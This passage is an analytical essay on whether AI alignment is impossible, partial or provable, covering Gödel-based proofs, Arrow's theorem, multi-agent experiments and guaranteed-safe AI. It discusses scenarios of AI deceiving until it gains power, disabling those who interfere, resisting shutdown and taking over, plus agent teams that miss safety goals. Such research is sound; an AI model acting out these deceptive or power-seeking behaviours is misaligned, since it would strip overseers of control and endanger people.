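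People choose which aeroplanes to build and stop building the ones that crash, so selection does not normally make technology harmful to its makers. Machinery that reproduces itself would not depend on people choosing to build it. Ellen compares safety controls to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria. The controls would slow the machinery's reproduction, so selection would tend to remove them.

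In an online exchange with Ellen, one critic replied that an aligned superintelligence would foresee all this and choose to prevent it. The critic said it could design a successor with error-correcting codes that would keep its copies uncorrupted until the end of the universe. The critic has a strong case about copying alone. Suppose a machine stores a program of ten trillion bits in eleven copies, each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any second, and every second the machine restores each bit to the majority value. A bit is permanently corrupted only if at least six of its eleven copies flip in the same second, which has a probability of about 5 × 10^−34. The chance that even one bit of the program is permanently corrupted in 500 years is then below one in ten billion. This calculation assumes that flips are independent and that the repair mechanism itself works, but if so,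 copying would almost certainly produce no inherited variation for selection to act on.

Ellen answered that error-correcting codes correct only one kind of error. Redundant copies catch flipped bits, checksums catch damaged messages, and virus scanners catch some malicious programs, but each layer of a computer system needs its own definition of an error. A perfectly preserved learning program can still learn something harmful. Ellen added that monitoring a piece of code takes more code, which also has side effects, so a system can never track all of its own effects.

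This is a good answer to the point about copying, but it doesn't establish step 4 in the form the argument needs. A controller doesn't have to track every effect to prevent the lethal ones. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules, and a superintelligence could monitor the oxygen in the atmosphere without tracing each machine's contribution to it. Ellen concedes that all control is incomplete and that what matters is whether more control is possible than is necessary. Nobody has worked out how much is possible or how much is necessary. *Limits to Control* avoids the comparison by defining a process as not sufficiently controllable if some of the unsafe states it explores fall outside even one fundamental limit to control. This standard is again very demanding, because it ignores how likely the process is to reach those states.

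The claim of eventual certainty also depends on how the risk changes over time. If the risk of extinction stays at 1 per cent per century, the cumulative risk reaches about 63 per cent after 100 centuries and keeps approaching 100 per cent. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the cumulative risk never exceeds 2 per cent. Ellen and Landry would need to show that no aligned system could reduce the risk fast enough.

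In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a more modest case that competition could still erode human control. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, decision-makers who resist the change lose out to those who don't, and companies that profit from it can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This could happen without power-seeking AI or self-reproducing machinery. They call the result a substantial risk, and their argument supports that claim much better than it would support a claim of certainty.

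Landry and Yampolskiy were among the researchers announced for the *Limits to Control Workshop* (2025), held at the University of Louisville. Its organisers wanted to formalise the subject and establish the boundaries of control, which suggests that they did not consider the question settled.

### Misalignment from incompleteness

A mathematical theorem might do what the argument from selection can't. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Witkowski and Zenil say that they have proved misalignment inevitable. Their argument begins with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved:

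1. An AI as general as a human must be able to carry out any computation, so it works within a formal framework to which Gödel's theorem applies.
2. It will meet true statements that it cannot prove there, and will have to fall back on rules of thumb or outside data.
3. Its behaviour is therefore unpredictable in some respects.
4. Any system built to control it is subject to the same theorem, so no stack of controllers makes it fully predictable.
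5. Therefore perfect alignment is impossible.

The last step, from unpredictability to misalignment, does not follow. An agent that pays invoices could come across an unprovable statement about whole numbers and do nothing about it. A die roll is unpredictable, but the result is always between one and six. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes the result as showing that a sufficiently general AI will explore behaviour that nobody predicted or planned for. That may well be true, but such behaviour could include finding a new cure for a disease. Establishing misalignment would require showing that some of the unpredictable behaviour is harmful.

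The *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* contains a second proof, based on the halting problem. It describes an agent that simulates a program, gives a constant answer once the program stops, and keeps changing its answers if it never stops. As in the floodgate argument, it follows that no general method can decide whether an agent's answers settle, but settled answers can be harmful and changing ones harmless. As with Rice's theorem, the result concerns arbitrary agents, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues extend it to "any LLM AI agent" (any agent built on a large language model).

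They add that the same proof makes it impossible to steer an AI, but their own example shows otherwise. If a developer adds a counter that fixes the agent's answer from the thousandth output onwards, the answer stops changing whether or not the simulated program stops. The developer has then steered the agent without being able to predict whether the program will stop.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that misalignment is unavoidable and propose to make use of it by running many AI systems with different goals, so that none can dominate. They call this "agentic neurodivergence". To test the idea, they ran debates on ten ethical topics, such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, and analysed 1,029 comments. Each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. One set of debates used models they class as proprietary, with a human expert making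 provocative arguments. The other used open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were told to act as provocateurs.

The proprietary models mostly kept their positions, while the open models often changed theirs. An earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), reports that the proprietary models' comments formed at most five clusters of similar meaning, compared with more than twelve for the open models. It interprets the greater variety as evidence of resilience.

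The cause of the difference is unclear because the open debates had two AI provocateurs and the others had one human provocateur. The classification is also odd, because LLaMA counts as proprietary even though Meta makes its weights available for download. LLaMA was the most easily influenced model in that group.

The measure of influence is also lenient. The study records a change of opinion when an index of a comment's meaning, tone and complexity drops below a threshold. The change can then be attributed to a provocateur if a proximity score exceeds 0.6. Half of that score reflects closeness in time and half reflects similarity in meaning. In a 50-comment debate, a comment that comes straight after a provocation gets about 0.4 for timing alone, so a similarity of just over 0.4, which adds just over 0.2, is enough. Two comments on the same topic could easily be that similar without one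 having influenced the other.

More fundamentally, the reported results concern what models said in conversation and do not show whether a varied group of AI systems would stop one of its members from seizing power. The open models' readiness to go along with extreme arguments could just as well be a danger, and the authors acknowledge that divergence "risks misalignment if it is not controlled".

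Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue mathematically for variety because the chance of all agents turning harmful falls exponentially with their number, if the agents are independent. If each of ten agents has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one is harmful is about 65 per cent, and the proposal works only if the others can contain it. Independence is also doubtful, since Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves suggest that shared biases in training data make the models resemble one another. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a shared flaw that makes every agent harmful, adding agents cannot bring the chance that all are harmful below 1 per cent. Yampolskiy, by contrast, considers several AIs harder to make safe than one.

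### Alignment and prediction

In their essay *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that results about arbitrary programs do not rule out safe AI, so they look for an obstacle that would apply to a particular superintelligence. They argue that alignment requires prediction, because knowing whether a system is aligned requires being able to tell whether its actions will lead to acceptable outcomes.

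One reply is that people only need to know the system's goal. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but everyone knows that it is trying to win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that nobody has an independent way to find out a trained system's goal. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned to seek red floors and start painting them once it has access to paint. Similarly, an article in Scientific American points out that a system that always tells the truth and one that will do so only until it gains power on a certain date behave identically before that date. Past behaviour alone can't distinguish them. It can't rule out that a bridge will collapse next January either, but engineers can also inspect the steel. People are much less able to inspect a large neural network.

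These examples show that recognising an aligned system requires some ability to predict it. A system could still be aligned without anyone being able to tell, so prediction is not a condition for alignment itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that the required prediction is impossible:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty, since it has to weigh the reasons to find out what it will decide.
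2. If a method existed for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system was safe, the system could apply that method to itself and so predict, with certainty, the results of any deliberation that bears on safety.
3. Therefore no such method exists.

Premise 2 assumes that the method is simpler than the system, so that the system can run it. The paper defends premise 1 as intuitively plausible but offers no proof. Premise 1 is plausible for the complete result of a deliberation, but not for every fact about that result. A chess program restricted to legal moves can establish in advance that its move will be legal, but not which move it will be. A safety check might similarly show that the system cannot take certain actions, without predicting which of the others it will choose.

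Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument does not apply to predictions that are merely very probable, such as people's everyday predictions that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They want any such prediction to come with a provable margin of error, and they doubt that this is feasible because of the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. On their reading, a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls, so a controller for a superintelligence would be just as complex and need as much checking. But the theorem establishes something weaker, which is roughly that the simplest of the best possible regulators responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. The regulator may respond identically to many different states. A thermostat, for example, has only two responses to all the possible arrangements of air in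 a room.

The essay asks researchers to take seriously the possibility that advanced AI is inherently unsafe, and to study how governments could prevent its development. It does not claim to have shown that alignment research is futile, and it says the argument should not discourage any of that research.

### Whether an aligned superintelligence could exist at all

*A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence*, an online post, tries to refute the impossibility claim directly. Its argument is non-constructive, meaning it aims to show that an aligned superintelligence exists among the possible programs without saying how to find it. The argument starts from the best outcome that people could bring about by following some finite list of instructions. A computer could hold a table that gives the right instruction for every situation. A machine that followed the table would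 achieve that outcome, so the post concludes that an aligned superintelligence is possible.

One commenter objected that a lookup table need not be a superintelligence. The author replied that anything that achieves the best possible outcome counts as one, but this makes the conclusion true by definition. Showing that a list of good instructions would be safe does not answer doubts about whether a machine much smarter than people could be safe. The same commenter pointed out that some functions may have no physical form. If matter in a region can take N different states, there are 2^N functions that assign yes or no to each state. Since 2^N is always more than N, there are not enough states to implement them all. The table would also be far too large to build, since it would need a row for every possible input. A compact program might do the same job, but the argument does not show that one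 exists.

Another commenter objected that the argument is about a final outcome, whereas safety has to continue for as long as the machine runs, and perhaps every process that includes a superintelligence carries a large risk of disaster. This critic later accepted a simpler argument that a system far more capable than people should also be better at holding back, so it could choose to do nothing harmful. This makes it very plausible that a harmless superintelligence could exist. But it might be harmless only because it did nothing, and then it would not meet Carlsmith's condition that people can safely use its main abilities.

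A more concrete proposal is to simulate the wisest and kindest people at 10,000 times normal speed. The simulation would be useful and would start out with human values. But in one year the simulated people would go through 10,000 years of thought while their power grew, and nobody knows whether anyone's values would survive that.

### A prize for proving impossibility

Before testing the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* asks what would have happened if they had found that it would. Governments might have secured the world's uranium and punished anyone who tried to enrich it. The post suggests a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible, in the hope that such a proof would persuade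 governments to stop the development of superintelligence. After readers objected that a prize should not presuppose the answer, the post's author agreed that a proof that alignment is possible should win as well.

Several readers doubted that a proof would have this effect. A company could reply that the proof's assumptions did not apply to its own system. And if the world already agreed that nobody should launch a superintelligence without a proof of safety, most of the political disagreement would be settled before anyone proved that no such proof exists. The physicists also knew what an explosion was and what it would mean for the air to burn, while alignment has no comparably clear definition.

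In reply to such comments, the author narrowed the target to a proof that nobody can guarantee alignment at ever higher levels of intelligence. Another undecidability theorem would not be enough. One commenter observed that the result would have to be "you can't prove any positive case", and knew of no problem for which such a result exists. The theorem could not cover every self-modifying program, because a trivial program can change its own code back and forth forever and provably do nothing else. It would therefore have to specify a level of ability and show that people cannot prove the alignment of any system above it.

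Even that would leave open the possibility of being 99.9 per cent certain. Yampolskiy quotes an older formulation by Yudkowsky, in which an impossibility proof would have to show that people cannot know one of two things with a low total probability of failure: that an AI's aims will stay stable through many rounds of self-modification, or that its decisions are tied to the consequences its programmers intended. Either proof would have to establish a minimum risk that people could not rule out with any design or evidence. That minimum would stop people from building a superintelligence only if it were higher than they were willing to accept.

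## The argument that alignment can be achieved only in part

A system can do everything people intend only if their intentions are consistent. Großmann doubts that anyone can verify alignment in general, and also argues that human aims conflict and change and that AI systems can harm society even when each one is aligned. If so, people could align AI with some aims, or with some people's aims, but could not solve alignment completely.

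### Group preferences that go in circles

Suppose three partners own a company that uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. They have to tell the agent whether to pay an invoice that looks slightly odd, ask a partner about it, or reject it. The first partner wants to keep suppliers happy and ranks the options, from best to worst, as pay, ask, reject. The second worries about fraud and ranks them ask, reject, pay. The third also worries about fraud but hates interruptions, and ranks them reject, pay, ask.

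Each partner's ranking makes sense, but majority preference doesn't combine them into a group ranking. The first and third partners prefer paying to asking, the first and second prefer asking to rejecting, and the second and third prefer rejecting to paying. Whatever the agent does, two of its three owners would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. The partners could vote in two rounds, but then the order of the votes determines the result. If they first choose between paying and asking, paying wins and then loses to rejecting. If they first choose between asking and rejecting, they end up paying, and if they first choose between rejecting and paying, they end up asking.

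The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that one might want any rule for combining rankings to meet:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
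- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

Arrow's theorem says that when a finite group has more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose the partners give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third, and the three options tie with three points each. The first partner then decides that asking is better than paying. Asking rises to four points and paying drops to two, so rejecting, still on three, now beats paying, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether paying is better than rejecting.

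The theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but rankings. If the partners could say how strongly they felt, on a scale that meant the same for all three, a rule could add up their scores, though Arrow thought such comparisons between people made no sense. Majority voting also avoids cycles if preferences vary less, for instance if all three partners saw the options as steps from lax to strict and liked each one less the further it was from their favourite. Partners stuck in a cycle can still toss a coin or let one of them decide, which gives the agent a clear instruction to follow.

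Cycles also affect how developers train language models. Developers commonly collect people's judgements about which of two responses is better and use them to fit a reward model, a program that gives every response a score. Scores can't represent a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent people's combined preferences exactly if and only if they contain no cycle. It also proves, for a standard model of how people rank things, that with three or more judges a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. If three people rank three responses at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, but a long list contains many sets of three. However, a cycle among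 three poor responses does no harm if people agree on a better one.

### Demands that no single objective can meet

Großmann cites Eckersley for the claim that results about social choice rule out an objective that meets every reasonable demand. But Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets Arrow's theorem aside, because its assumptions may not apply to AI systems. The paper relies instead on population ethics, where even one person's moral convictions can form a cycle. Suppose we measure how well a life goes with a number, where anything above zero is worth living and 3 is still barely so. Start with a million people at 100:

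1. Raise them all to 101 and add 999 million people at 1. Nobody has lost anything and the new lives are worth living, so this is no worse.
2. Put everyone at 2 instead. The average rises from 1.1 to 2 and the inequality disappears, so this is at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is better.
4. There are now a billion people whose lives are barely worth living. Most people would say that this is no better than the million excellent lives at the start.

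Steps 1 to 3 imply that the last population is better than the first, which contradicts step 4. Each step illustrates a general condition that Eckersley takes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The condition behind step 2 is only that levelling is acceptable if there are enough badly-off people, and the example assumes that 999 million is enough. An objective function gives every outcome a number, so it must violate at least one of the four conditions. Learning the objective from human feedback does not avoid this if the result is still a single ranking of all outcomes.

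Some philosophers give up the fourth condition. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into a powerful system while people disagree about it, and proposes that the system treat its objective as uncertain. In one version of this proposal, the system can decline to compare two outcomes. It must leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three would settle the fourth.

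In the other version, the system gives each comparison a probability. Every possible ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25 per cent or more. For a cycle with n steps, the bound is 1/n. The system could act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person.

Eckersley also conjectures that uncertainty would make powerful systems safer. An agent certain of an open-ended goal would try to disable anyone who might interfere, while an uncertain agent would leave others alone unless they threatened a wide range of goals. The paper proves neither conjecture, and the second looks doubtful. If money, computing power and staying switched on would help with every goal the agent considers possible, uncertainty about which goal is right gives it no reason to do without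 them.

The impossibility result is sound, but its practical importance depends on the system. An AI agent that processes invoices never has to choose between a million people and a billion. Eckersley is more concerned with systems that allocate doctors' time or choose military targets, and argues that they already face milder forms of the same conflict. Such a system cannot satisfy every moral conviction its users hold, but the officials who make these decisions now cannot do so either.

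### A target that moves

People's aims also change, which need not be a problem when the change has nothing to do with AI. If the partners decide next year to reject odd invoices, they can change the instruction, and an agent that accepts correction will follow the new one.

Großmann's more troubling case is "performative target shift", in which an AI system changes the preferences by which people will later judge it. Suppose the agent asks for approval so often that the partners start approving everything unread, and after three years they tell it to stop asking. The agent now does what they intend, but only because its requests wore them down. Großmann expects a similar shift on a larger scale, as everyday contact with AI makes people more willing to let it act on its own.

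One safeguard is to write down the intention before deployment and judge the system against it. Großmann recommends this for another reason, that outcomes are a poor guide to alignment. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its makers could reasonably have called it aligned. If transformers later did great harm, people judging by results would have to call the same system misaligned. But a written intention can become outdated for good reasons. The partners might have stopped asking for approvals because the agent had proved reliable. Deciding whether they changed their minds for good reasons or from fatigue requires judgement about how the change happened, which a record of their original intention can't supply.

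### Fair procedures and workable compromises

People who disagree about values can still agree on how to settle their disagreements. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and that this does not require identifying the true morality first. Such principles could come from existing agreement, as on human rights, which people support for different religious and philosophical reasons. They could also come from what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society (John Rawls's "veil of ignorance"), or from voting and public discussion. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this into the view that AI should be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces.

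Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, though the new problem may be easier. People often accept a court's decision or an election result that they dislike, so they can accept a process without agreeing on everything else.

A bigger difficulty is that agreed principles can be too vague to guide a system. Gabriel cites an analysis of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) points to similar evidence that principles conflict or don't favour either response in many of the training cases that people label. Someone, or the model itself, then has to interpret them. Razeghi adds that many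 of these interpretations show up only in the model's responses once it is in use, so a fair process would have to continue after deployment.

Another reply is to accept that aims conflict and look for a good compromise. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) discusses measures of fairness that no program can satisfy together, except in special cases. Suppose a bank's program flags loan applicants as likely to default. In one group 50 per cent would default, and in another 20 per cent. In both groups the program flags 80 per cent of those who would default, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would default. It therefore wrongly flags 20 per cent of the applicants who would repay in the first group, but only 5 per cent in the second. Unless its predictions are perfect, the program cannot equalise these error rates without making one of the other two measures differ between the groups.

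The conflict is often small in practice. With default rates of 22 and 20 per cent, the program would wrongly flag about 5.6 and 5 per cent of reliable applicants. Dai and Xiao cite a study of 18 real data sets in which slightly looser requirements left many models that nearly met conflicting standards at once. Großmann agrees that conflicting aims don't prevent useful systems, but adds that somebody must keep deciding how much of each aim to give up. This seems right, and it makes alignment partial in a fairly ordinary sense, since the bank's program could do exactly what its owners chose and still fall short of what some applicants considered fair.

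### Aligned agents in groups

Großmann also claims that aligned systems do not necessarily make a society safe. This is obvious in principle, since two hostile states could each have an AI that did exactly what its generals intended, and the result could be war. Großmann is more interested in harm that nobody intends. For example, AI makes it easy to file hundreds of comments on a proposed regulation, which could overwhelm an agency even if every comment were legitimate.

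Two recent experiments tested what happens when AI agents work in groups. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

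To save money, the teams let their programs miss far more sepsis cases than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and only about 5 and 1 for the other two models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade off misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor predictor of how its teams would behave on the other.

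Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. On that task, Mythos Preview teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed that it was missing patients. Across all five models, single agents' 24-point advantage shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and on the recommender it held consistently for only one model. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Teams did best when the manager wrote a safety specification and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file.

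The study treats the single agent's choice as the aligned one. Nobody had told the agents which goal mattered more, so the teams chose a different compromise without disobeying anyone. Most people would prefer the single agent's choice when a missed case is fatal, but that is a value judgement.

In the other experiment, the agents worked for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users shared a scarce resource. They compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents that each served one user. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, developers competed to have their code merged before a release deadline. In a third, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results, as a percentage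 of the best achievable outcome, for two Anthropic models when team members could message one another.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

The causes varied. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In a fourth set of scenarios, personal assistants placed a group order or booking meant to honour one user's special request. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had read it only about half to two-thirds of the time, because agents often checked out before reading their messages. When Paliskara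 and colleagues reran failed episodes with checkout blocked until the agent had read everything, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 episodes succeeded, against 46 per cent in a plain rerun. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score to 95 per cent, above the single agent's.

These are mostly failures of coordination, and neither study began with agents known to be perfectly aligned. Großmann acknowledges this weakness in similar experiments. The two studies do support the claim that good behaviour by one agent on its own is weak evidence about a group. Developers can respond by testing the group, but Großmann objects that the same problem then arises when the group meets other groups, institutions and people. This is a good reason not to expect a certificate for one model to cover society as a whole. Testing groups can still be useful, because in both studies fairly simple changes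 to how the agents were organised removed much or all of the gap.

### What people with different values can agree on

Suppose the partners add a fourth option, in which the agent sends the company's entire balance to a stranger. All three rank it last. They still disagree about the other three options, but by Arrow's third condition any acceptable group ranking must put this one below all of them. Similarly, people who agree on little else nearly all want AI not to kill everyone. Gabriel calls avoiding unsafe outcomes a "minimalist" conception of alignment, and thinks that people behind the veil of ignorance would probably agree that AI should be safe. Carlsmith's definition of a solution is also modest, since it doesn't require an AI to share anyone's ideal values.

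Großmann replies that avoiding catastrophe assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, whereas in a complex society small changes can combine and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw. For instance, an AI might explain an unfamiliar computer system to a group of hackers. Each answer might be harmless on its own, but together they could make possible an attack that the group would otherwise have abandoned. This difficulty is serious, but it comes from ignorance about consequences, so people would face it even if they all had the same values.

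Disagreement returns when people ask how much risk to accept. Someone dying of a disease that a superintelligence might cure could reasonably accept a 5 per cent chance of disaster that a healthy person would refuse. The two would agree about which outcome to avoid but disagree about whether to switch the system on. A fair process might settle their disagreement, but no guarantee about the system could.

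The technical problem also exists independently of any conflict between values. If an AI system affected only one person, whose aims were perfectly clear and never changed, its developers would still need to train a neural network that reliably pursued those aims, and to find out whether they had succeeded. Some protections would be useful however a dispute over values was resolved. The payment gate, for example, suits all three partners, because none of them wants money to leave without approval.

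Gabriel doubts that developers can solve the whole technical problem first and choose the values later. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward, which resembles the utilitarian aim of producing as much happiness as possible. It may be harder to train such a system to respect a right that no gain in the total can override. If so, the choice of training method could favour some people's values over others' before anyone had chosen between them.

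## The case for demanding mathematical guarantees

A company that can't align an AI agent with everything its owners want can still prove that the agent never sends money without approval. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to require such proofs for running any powerful AI. They argue that nothing else can guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, let alone over superintelligence.

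### Proof against a smarter adversary

Most security measures work only as long as no attacker is clever enough to get around them. The designer of a filter for an AI's outputs will block the tricks they think of, but a smarter AI may think of others. Even a superintelligence, however, can't do the impossible. It could not find the largest prime number, because there isn't one. If people can prove that a system cannot take some action, they don't need to outwit it to prevent that action.

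People also don't need to trust whoever wrote a formal proof, because a simple program can check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker with 300 lines of code, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is much harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If a proof requires 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about a trillion candidates. If it splits into two halves of 20 choices that can be searched separately, there are only about two million. AI already handles enormous searches well in chess and Go, and a wrong proof would do no damage because the checker would reject it.

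This suggests a way to get work out of an AI that may be hostile. People write a specification, the AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it, and a computer runs the program only if it has verified the proof. George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in 1998 for much more modest properties. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the check into hardware. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Chips that run only certified programs could stop the design work, and similar checks in DNA synthesisers and drones could stop the later stages. The scheme needs a worldwide standard, since checks in new synthesisers achieve little if the terrorists can find an old synthesiser without them.

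Tegmark and Omohundro consider large neural networks too messy to verify, so under their proposal the programs people finally run would mostly be ordinary code. Networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then turn those methods into code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach as worth researching. It illustrates the approach's limits with a physicist who can program a method for steering a rocket but not the method their brain uses to recognise their mother. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might need to be an AGI already before it could write out everything it knows as code. As an alternative, they suggest that a second AI could study the first one's network and reconstruct its methods.

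They conclude that people who favour other approaches "owe a detailed explanation of how they guarantee success". They use Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his incompleteness theorem) to argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every structure that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable AI may well find it.

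If no input can put a finite machine into a bad state, a list of all the states it can reach would in principle prove this. But even a small memory allows far too many states to list, so the only proof might be too long for anyone to write down. The lack of a known proof therefore doesn't show that there is a flaw, let alone one that an AI could find. Some flaws are also harmless in practice. No proof can rule out someone guessing the 128-bit key to a lock, but at a billion guesses a second, the chance of success within a century is about 1 in 10^20.

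A rule against deploying anything without an unconditional proof would rule out even the proposed hardware locks. They rely on digital signatures, which can be secure only if P differs from NP, and nobody has proved that. It is more reasonable to ask for a proof that starts from stated assumptions, or for a proven limit on the probability of failure.

A proof also protects only against what the specification forbids. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's easier goals is software that provably lets nobody into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A system with that code could have met the specification, because anyone who guessed the code would have had valid credentials.

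### The three parts of a guaranteed safe design

Tegmark and Omohundro, with 15 co-authors, also wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which accepts probability bounds as well as outright proofs. Its design combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Bottom of the scale | Around the middle | Top of the scale |
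|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (level 3) | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (levels 0 to 7) | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties (level 3) | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that make the system fail (level 4) | A sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

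Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier tests the system and can calculate how much its tests leave uncovered. From level 9, it gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model. A strong verifier cannot make up for weakness in the other two parts. If the world model is a neural network that nobody understands (level 1), even a flawless proof shows only that the system is safe in the network's model of the world.

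People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list a range of things a person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier could then check every one. This is cautious, but the range has to leave some things out. If it includes pedestrians who leap in front of cars without warning, the verifier will never allow a self-driving car to move.

Only a top-level specification would amount to a guarantee of alignment as a whole. Even at lower levels, a single broad term such as "harmful" causes problems. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that never gives harmful medical advice, and measures harm by counting hospital admissions. A chatbot that tells sick people to stay at home would score well. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a measure may track harm in normal use and still fail once a capable system optimises for it.

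Critics object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This reply is weak because a safety proof needs a model that covers everything the system might do, whereas an attacker needs only one that is good enough for a single plan to succeed. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in its weights, where nobody can audit it.

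A better reply from advocates of guarantees is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model means writing them down so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Rival states could also check each other's certificates without trusting each other, much as they inspect each other's nuclear sites. The paper also points out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

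### A battery controller

Suppose a village stores solar power in a battery that can safely hold 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A neural network decides every minute how much to charge or discharge the battery, and aims to buy electricity when it is cheap. The battery is overloaded if it holds more than 1,000 kWh. The village's specification is that the chance of an overload in any year must be at most 1 in 1,000.

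In the engineers' world model, the energy stored at the end of a minute equals the meter reading at the start plus the amount ordered, give or take 5 kWh. This margin allows for meter errors and sudden sunshine. The chance that the error exceeds 5 kWh in any given minute is at most one in a billion. In the model, the battery can always discharge quickly enough to follow orders.

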